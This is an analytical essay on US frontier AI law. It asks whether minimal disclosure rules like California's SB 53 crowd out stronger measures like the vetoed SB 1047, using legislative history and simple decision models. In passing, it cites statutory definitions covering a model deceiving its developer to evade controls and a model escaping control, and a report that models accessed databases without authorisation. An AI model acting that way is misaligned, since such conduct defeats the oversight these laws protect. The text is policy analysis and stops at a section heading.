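# Whether minimal, architecture-neutral AI rules crowd out stronger frontier regulation

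## The minimal core, the stronger rules and what "crowding out" means

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, only states have enacted such laws so far. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws mainly require companies to disclose how they manage severe risks and what happened when something went wrong. People who disagree sharply about where AI is heading can often accept duties like these, partly because the duties make sense whatever kind of system comes next. The dispute is over how a modest law affects the chances of a stricter one.

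That dispute centres on two California bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

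Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It has no audit requirement, shutdown duty or bar on release.

### Frontier models and the compute trigger

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models.

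That definition changes as the technology advances, which is awkward for a statute because companies have to know whether the law covers them. SB 53 therefore uses a numerical threshold, under which a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares this quantity to the total number of bead movements on an abacus, regardless of their speed. Most of SB 53's duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

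Few models met the 10^26 compute test at first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the number at three in May 2026, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25, where the European Union's heaviest duties begin, and 10^26. Sexton cites a projection that 239 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030.

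*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains why a regulator might use training compute. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Training compute is therefore a rough measure of what a model can do, and a regulator can use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

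Training compute can fail as a stand-in for capability, because a developer can also make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. A model under the threshold might then match one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in one demonstration used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another way, distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

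### Rules that do not depend on how a system works

A rule is architecture-agnostic if neither its trigger nor its duties depend on how developers built or trained the AI system. For example, a duty to notify a state agency within fifteen days whenever an AI system contributes to a death would apply to a giant language model, a small specialised one or a design nobody has thought of yet, because the death triggers it, whatever the system's design. A duty to publish a risk assessment for any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations is not architecture-agnostic. It is based on the theory that dangerous capability comes from very large training runs, and if developers find another route, the rule will miss the models it was meant to cover.

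SB 53 mixes the two kinds. Its incident reports concern injury, loss of control and deception, but only developers of frontier models have to file them, and only about those models. The law encourages reports about other foundation models. One reportable event, the theft of "model weights" (the numbers that training adjusts), presupposes a particular way of building AI. The revenue condition does not depend on a model's design. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed going much further in that direction by regulating large AI companies as entities, much as American law treats insurers, because triggers based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date.

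In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called it a key question whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later, he signed a law with the same 10^26 figure in it. "Architecture-agnostic" therefore describes the tools better than the statutes that contain them. California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

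### Which tools belong to which group

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Most of the nine also protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. The minimal core is roughly the set of most widely accepted measures, which CSIS calls the "minimum common denominator". Stronger rules constrain what a company may do. SB 1047 contained a version of nearly all of them, so its text is a convenient guide to what each would involve.

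| Tool | Group | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Core | Write down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and put the document online. |
| Incident report | Core | Tell the authorities about listed kinds of serious event by a deadline. |
| Whistleblower protection | Core | Let employees report severe dangers or violations without gagging or punishing them. |
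| Liability | Core in some versions | Pay for harm that the law attributes to its AI system or its conduct. |
| Required testing | Stronger | Test models for dangerous capabilities by a procedure that meets a legal standard. |
| Third-party audit | Stronger | Have an independent body check whether it obeys the law and its own framework. |
| Duty of care | Stronger | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, whatever its own framework contains. |
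| Shutdown capability | Stronger | Be able to halt training promptly and stop every copy of the model it controls. |
| Power to block a model | Stronger | Keep a model off the market if the law or a regulator forbids its release. |

The groups are not sharply separated. SB 53 goes beyond pure disclosure, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company decides what the framework contains, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Under SB 1047 the company would also have written its own protocol, but that protocol would have had to satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care. So a fair test of whether a rule is "stronger" is how much of the standard someone other than the company sets.

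In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. Disclosure rules would have given the public some information about such a release, whereas a regulator with the power to block releases could have stopped it.

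Incident reporting also varies in strength, because each law defines the reportable event differently. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four things:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

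A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. SB 1047's list was wider and included some thefts of model weights in which nobody was hurt.

### Floors and ceilings

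A floor is a minimum standard that other or later laws may exceed. Legislators often make this explicit with a savings clause, a provision listing which other laws survive. SB 53's savings clause makes its duties "cumulative" with duties under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. The act does not prevent California from passing a stricter statute next year. In its findings, the legislature anticipates that further legislation may be needed if models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier become dangerous.

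A legal ceiling is a standard that other governments may not legally exceed. It usually results from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law or state law displaces local law. SB 53 is a ceiling for California's cities because it overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois has also reserved AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would combine similar disclosure duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

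A weak standard can also limit a stronger one through a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. SB 53 has only a loosely similar provision, which lets a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. Following that standard does not protect the developer from a lawsuit over harm.

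A political ceiling exists when lawmakers could legally go further but do not, because the earlier law reduced their will or power to do so. It is harder to find than a legal ceiling, which anyone can see by reading the statute, because identifying it requires knowing why lawmakers did not go further.

### The counterfactual test

A weaker rule crowds out a stronger one if lawmakers would have adopted the stronger rule had they not adopted the weaker one. Having a weak law and no strong one is not enough to show this, since lawmakers might not have adopted the strong law anyway.

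California has a mild AI law, SB 53, and lacks a stricter one, SB 1047, but this doesn't show that the mild law crowded out the strict one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before SB 53 became law. Both outcomes may have a single cause, such as industry opposition that could stop a strict bill and would tolerate a mild one. A governor who expects a milder bill to follow may also find it easier to veto a strict one. In that case the cause would be the prospect of a weak law, and the evidence would have to concern what Newsom expected in 2024.

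The claim is easier to assess by comparing two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that a state adopts a stronger rule within, say, five years of passing the weak law, and let *q* be the probability that it would have done so in the same period without the weak law. If *p* is lower than *q*, the weak law crowds out stronger rules. If *p* is higher, the weak law makes them more likely, and if the two are equal, it has no effect.

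Put like this, *q* limits how much damage a weak law can do by crowding out a stronger one. If the stronger rule had only a 5 percent chance anyway, the weak law cannot have lowered that chance by more than five percentage points, however effectively it satisfied everyone. Many arguments about crowding out are therefore disagreements about *q*, that is, about whether a strict law was ever within reach. The choice of period matters too, because a weak law could delay a stronger one for two years but make it more likely over ten. Even if the weak law did make a stronger one less likely, that would not prove it a mistake, since it may do some good in the meantime.

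Nobody can observe *q* directly for a state that has already passed the weak law, so the evidence is indirect. That evidence differs for each of the three possible answers.

If weak laws block stronger ones, we should expect lawmakers to drop strict provisions they had backed and cite the existing law as a reason. We should also expect strict bills to be weakened after the weak law passes, and weakened less where nobody treats that law as the benchmark. New York's RAISE Act still prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version dropped the prohibition and moved close to SB 53. CSIS suggests a possible "lock-in effect" from the California law, which is a reasonable reading. But CSIS also describes the same few companies lobbying on all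 of these bills, and SB 53 lost its own audit requirement before there was any California benchmark. Lobbying alone might have produced the same result in New York.

If weak laws make stricter ones easier to pass, the stricter laws should build on their definitions, agencies or reports, and lawmakers should cite what companies disclosed. SB 53's supporters intend this effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but also warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) expected SB 53 to help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California.

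Illinois looks like the best example of a weak law preparing the way for a stronger one, since its law closely follows SB 53's definitions and thresholds and adds a mandatory annual audit. But in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois policymakers were already considering a bill with annual third-party audits. Any claim that a weak law helped or hurt stronger regulation needs a comparison with what would have happened without it.

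If weak laws have no effect on strict proposals, those proposals should do about as well after weak laws pass as before, and their success should depend on other things, such as elections, lobbying or a frightening new model. Federal policy in 2026 hints at this. The Trump administration had opposed state AI rules, but after the Mythos model appeared, it briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, then settled for a voluntary scheme in June. CSIS attributes the shift to the model's abilities, not to state laws.

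Whether minimal rules crowd out stronger ones may depend on where they are passed. Once a weak law passes, it becomes the policy that stays in force if a later proposal fails, which bargaining theorists call the "status quo". In one state, that may give reformers a text to build on, but if Congress passes the same text, it may become the standard that no state is allowed to exceed.

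## The case for starting with tools that most sides accept

Many people who want stronger frontier rules would still pass the minimal core first. They argue that people who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on the core, that it should do some good however the technology develops, and that it will produce evidence for later rules. These are good reasons to prefer the core to no law but much weaker reasons to prefer it to a strict law, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

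### Agreement without shared reasons

The argument from agreement comes from legal theory. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. He thought this was an important source of stability in liberal democracy as well as in court.

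Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. At the time, researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable future systems seemed to form rival camps. Stix and Maas proposed that the camps cooperate on particular policies without resolving their deeper disagreement. They thought this made sense when the disagreement was unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem was urgent. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as something such agreements made possible.

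They also cite history to argue that division weakens experts' influence on policy. In 2003 a public dispute between two scientists, Drexler and Smalley, reduced nanotechnology to a caricature and, in their view, wasted a chance to involve politicians in developing it responsibly. By contrast, the experts who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete policy goals and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the success. Still, unity plausibly helps, because lawmakers can dismiss a divided field as a collection of interest groups.

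Incident reporting for frontier AI is one tool that people with different expectations could both support. Those who expect AI systems to escape human control want early warning of it, while those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, want to know which products are hurting people. Both groups can vote for the same reporting deadline. Transparency bills have also had sponsors from both parties. In July 2025, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was adding transparency duties to SB 53, and the Republican state representative Sarah Lightner had recently introduced a transparency bill in Michigan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

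Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. People who agree on a policy without discussing the reasons for it may not know how far their agreement extends, so it can collapse when the next question comes up. Settling early on one policy may also cut short the discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. This is close to crowding out, but it happens among advocates, before any legislature has voted. An agreement may also cover only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything. SB 53 mostly avoids that last problem because it has deadlines and penalties, though "safety framework" is a loose enough term for its supporters to imagine quite different documents.

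Supporters of the core can still disagree about what should come next. After a meeting of experts in Italy, Carnegie Endowment (2024) hoped that areas of consensus would become a "springboard for tackling harder issues". A company might support the same measures because it expects them to satisfy the public and end the matter. Carnegie and the company could both back the bill, although at most one of them would be right about its effects.

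### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Planners who can't tell which of several futures is likely sometimes look for a policy that does acceptably in all of them, rather than one that does best in a single predicted future. This approach, called robust decision-making, suits AI policy because the forecasts differ so much.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of a similar approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and limit harm from any source. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a stronger case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling for a broad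 portfolio of defences in which alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is only one part and resilience "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that still work under those conditions.

This argument applies only partly to the minimal core. Publishing a safety framework does not make a hospital's computers harder to attack, and much of what resilience requires would happen outside AI companies. Like resilience, though, the core does not depend on a particular forecast. Kapoor and colleagues also call for better evidence about AI's progress and effects, which disclosure might supply.

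It is less clear that robustness favours a weak law over a strict one. Suppose there are only two possible futures, and we score three policies in each, using invented figures.

| Policy | AI advances slowly | Dangerous abilities arrive quickly |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure law | 5 | 10 |
| Strict law | −20 | 60 |

The disclosure law beats no law in both futures, which helps explain why people with opposite forecasts support it. It also has the best worst case, since it never scores below 5, while the strict law could score −20. A cautious planner might choose disclosure for that reason alone.

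But many planners measure robustness by regret, the gap between a policy's score in some future and the best score available in that future. The disclosure law has no regret if AI advances slowly and a regret of 50 if it advances quickly. The strict law has a regret of 25 in the slow future and none in the fast one. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose the strict law. So whether a modest law is robust depends on how badly it does in the fast future.

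*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency and verification may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers. If officials learned from a company's disclosures that a catastrophe was about to happen, they would need legal authority to respond, which a federal law modelled on SB 53 would not give them. This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker one to passing a disclosure law, since even officials with no emergency powers are better off knowing about the danger.

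### Rules that produce evidence for later rules

SB 53's sponsors meant it to carry out the recommendations that Bommasani and colleagues made to Governor Newsom in June 2025. Those recommendations rest mostly on an argument that starts from what an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait for better evidence and AI abilities suddenly leap ahead, it may be too late to prevent harm.

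Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. A legislature can adopt these without first deciding how dangerous frontier AI is, and can use the results to decide what else to do. Their report took no position on any particular bill.

The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues cite support early action, but not all of them support starting small. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses it exploited, and a 1976 article had documented 339 computer-related crimes in a single year. Officials still dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet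 became commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to make good policy does not last indefinitely. In this case, though, there was already a good deal of evidence but no requirement to build safer systems.

Their tobacco case is even more awkward for a strategy of starting with disclosure. It describes a disclosure rule that suited the industry, and it appears in the report that gave California its case for disclosure. The first federal rule, in 1966, made companies print a line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that single line and against tougher warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Bommasani and colleagues believe stronger warnings could have changed smoking habits more. They conclude that transparency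 alone is insufficient, because a company can distort what the public understands, and that someone independent has to check its claims.

In Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues point out that by November 2026 some risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without authorisation. They describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. They also write that the law should not be "the final chapter" and argue that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

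Support also comes from the political right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Carnegie has a different emphasis, on what governments need to learn, but supports much the same measures, which makes this an agreement of the kind Sunstein described.

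Calls for more evidence can also become a way to avoid acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation. They count Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 among recent calls for evidence in AI policy, though they don't accuse everyone who makes such calls of bad faith. They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided because companies choose what to reveal and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Lawmakers may never get the evidence if they wait for companies to volunteer it.

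Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and "process" regulation limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules give a government the understanding it lacks.

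They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, internal risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute. They expect such rules to change behaviour as well as provide information. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since a court might see the document. If the law requires the document, and courts and the public can examine it, a company has a reason to make sure the document shows good practice.

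Their list differs from the minimal core, however, because it includes third-party risk assessments, which SB 53 leaves out. Anyone who accepts their reasoning should want more than SB 53 now, even without new evidence of danger.

The evidence argument also depends on disclosures being able to produce findings that would change what lawmakers do, and that would reach them early enough. Otherwise, opponents can object to a second law, just as they did to the first, that more evidence is needed. Legislators could guard against this by specifying in advance which findings would trigger a stronger duty, but SB 53 has no such clause. Whether its disclosures have produced useful evidence so far is a separate factual question.

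Some opponents of process rules fear that the information these rules produce will lead to tougher laws, as supporters hope it will. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. Companies may not like this answer to the slippery-slope objection, but it is hard to fault.

### Minimal and architecture-agnostic are separate properties

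Advocates sometimes recommend starting with tools that most sides accept because they expect those tools to survive changes in technology. Stix and Maas expected agreements between the camps to favour rules that neither assume further advances in AI nor become obsolete when those advances happen. But a rule can demand much or little whether or not it depends on a system's design.

| | Modest duties | Strong duties |
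|---|---|---|
| **Depends on how developers built the model** | SB 53: publish a framework and report incidents, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | SB 1047: take reasonable care, keep a shutdown capability and hire an auditor, for models above a similar threshold |
| **Does not depend on it** | A duty to report any death that an AI system contributes to | A ban on releasing any AI system that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe |

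Robustness to new architectures is not, by itself, a reason to prefer weak rules. SB 53 is modest, yet its main duties depend on a measure of training compute. A general ban on unreasonably risky releases would be about as strong as AI regulation gets, and it would apply equally to designs nobody has invented yet. SB 1047 and the bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 both contained such a ban, though SB 1047's applied only above a compute threshold. Removing that threshold would have made the ban architecture-neutral without weakening it.

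Compute thresholds may even be a reason to keep duties light. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they suited a period when progress came mainly from larger training runs. Those runs needed scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was attempting one. If progress comes from other sources, thresholds will misclassify more models. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules because such a mistake leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. With a release ban, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through. A legislature that wants strong duties therefore has more reason to look for a better trigger.

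In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules that apply based on the company rather than the model. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so the law would cover few companies.

Their main evidence against compute thresholds is a pair of OpenAI models from around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The frontier model, o1, improved on its predecessors largely through training that taught it to reason before answering, not through a much larger training run. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

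Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that "training compute" is hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a statute has to specify whether that computing counts. It also has to cover runs that fail and restart, and perhaps models that keep learning after release. If a developer uses an existing model to find a more efficient design, a new model built on that design might fall below the threshold even though it is more capable. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

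A trigger based on the company avoids most of these puzzles. It also lets the law cover activities that can't be seen in any single model's properties, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. SB 53 already takes this approach in part through its revenue condition, but revenue is a poor measure of how much research a company does. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell could fall outside SB 53's main duties, while a test based on research spending would include it. Both tests would miss a small company that had found a cheap way to develop dangerous capabilities.

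Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. Their trigger would work with a duty to publish a framework or with a much stricter set of duties, which is further evidence that choosing a trigger does not settle which duties to impose.

AEI's point about prescriptive rules does count against some strong laws. A statute that specified a particular test for a particular kind of model could be obsolete within a year. A duty of reasonable care contains no such details, so new technology doesn't make it obsolete in the same way. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that there is much uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm. This lack of evidence may be a good reason to wait before passing a strong law, but it would apply even if AI architectures never changed again.

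### Accepting the core or holding out

Reformers who want a strong law have to decide whether to accept the core when it is offered. To see what their choice depends on, suppose for illustration that having no law is worth 0, the core 30 and the strong law 100.

Suppose reformers who refuse the core have a 0.4 chance of getting the strong law and otherwise get nothing. Refusing is then worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. If they accept the core, they get 30 for certain, plus a chance *c* that the strong law follows and adds another 70. Accepting is then worth 30 + 70*c*, which exceeds 40 when *c* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent.

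That figure is well below the 40 percent chance of a strong law if reformers hold out. If passing the core halved that chance to 20 percent, it would clearly crowd out stronger regulation, but accepting it would still be worth 44, compared with 40 for holding out. Reformers could therefore be right to accept a weak law even if it makes a stronger one less likely.

The result is sensitive to how much good the core does and how likely the strong law was. The table gives the value of *c* above which accepting is better.

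| Chance of the strong law if reformers hold out | If the core is worth 30 | If the core is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Accept whatever *c* is | 11% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 56% |

Critics of SB 53 would put the core nearer 10. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which also suggests a low score. But if companies abandon voluntary promises, a law that holds them to published ones is worth more. How much more is debatable, because SB 53 lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and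 its reasons.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that reformers who hold out and fail get nothing. In California, SB 53 passed a year after SB 1047 failed. If reformers could always get the core after losing the bigger fight, holding out would be worth 40 plus 0.6 × 30, or 58. Accepting would then be better only if *c* were above 0.4, meaning that passing the core made the strong law more likely. Crowding out therefore matters most when the modest law will still be available later.

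The model leaves out delay. A strong law that arrives in five years protects nobody before then, whereas the core starts working at once. The model also leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe in the meantime that a strong law would have prevented. Such a catastrophe may be irreversible, and it could change the politics so much that the original probabilities no longer apply. Finally, the model omits partial strengthening. A legislature can add an audit without adding a release ban, and the result might be worth 50 or 60. If amending an existing law is easier than passing a new one, that favours accepting the core.

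The same arithmetic applies to a company that dislikes both laws. If the core costs it 5, the strong law costs it 100, and blocking the core leaves a 40 percent chance of the strong law, then blocking has an expected cost of 40. Supporting the core costs 5 + 95*c*, which is less than 40 only if *c* is below about 37 percent. On these numbers, the company should support the core only if it expects the core to make a strong law less likely, and reformers should still accept the core as long as *c* is above 14 percent. Real companies may have other motives. For example, a company that already follows the practices in SB 53 gains when the law imposes them on its competitors.

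## What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the bills shared two of their three sponsoring groups. Comparing their texts is therefore the best way to see what reformers lost by accepting the core. The timing also matters, because California had dropped all the lost provisions before Newsom signed SB 53.

### SB 1047 as it passed

Summaries of SB 1047 disagree partly because the bill kept changing. *SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, and a new Frontier Model Division would have overseen the process. The version the California Legislature passed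 in late August replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and dropped both the division and the certificate.

The final version of SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning, or further training on new data, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the law to models that cost less to train.

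SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out tests for "critical harm" and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the full one to the Attorney General on request. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model with little human oversight that would be crimes if a person committed them.

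Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, which compares a person's conduct with what a sensible person would have done in the same position. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how the developer's practices compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks, with no single factor being decisive.

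SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing. Developers would have judged the risk themselves rather than applying for a licence, and the Attorney General could have challenged their judgement in court. The shutdown duty applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have had to disable a model that other people had already downloaded.

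From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report. Each year, a senior executive would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

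Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model whose training compute cost $1 billion. A developer whose only violation was publishing its protocol late would have faced no civil penalty, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to comply. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

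SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's audit rules, safety guidance and compute thresholds. It would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off their access.

### The opposition and the veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, as did the developers OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Committee staff had argued in June that the requirements were "not onerous", since the companies already claimed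 to carry out similar risk assessments. The Los Angeles Times still mentioned the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had that much support in the Senate but not in the Assembly, so whether it became law depended on the governor.

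Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mainly objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same stringent standards as one making critical decisions.

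Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he thought SB 1047 was not grounded in "empirical evidence and science", which for him included an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom's objection that size thresholds create a false sense of security applies equally to SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue condition. The best defence of his position is that the public would expect less protection from a disclosure law and so be less misled by it.

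In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi disputed the other objection, about how people use a system. He argued that once a developer has built an unsafe model, the state can't enforce restrictions on what people do with it, so the rules have to apply to development. This argument is persuasive for a model that anyone can download, but less so for one that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can at least watch for misuse.

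Newsom's veto message did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown duty, the duty of care or the penalties, so it doesn't show which of them he would have accepted in a differently designed bill.

The veto message offers some evidence on whether weaker laws made the veto easier. Newsom pointed to more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous thirty days, and he promised to work with the legislature on a way forward that included legislation. Both could have made the veto easier to defend. But he presented these laws as examples of evidence-based regulation. He did not claim that they made a frontier law unnecessary or suggest that the next frontier bill should be weak.

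SB 1047's sponsors were unwilling to accept a weaker bill after the veto. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and promised to keep campaigning in California.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

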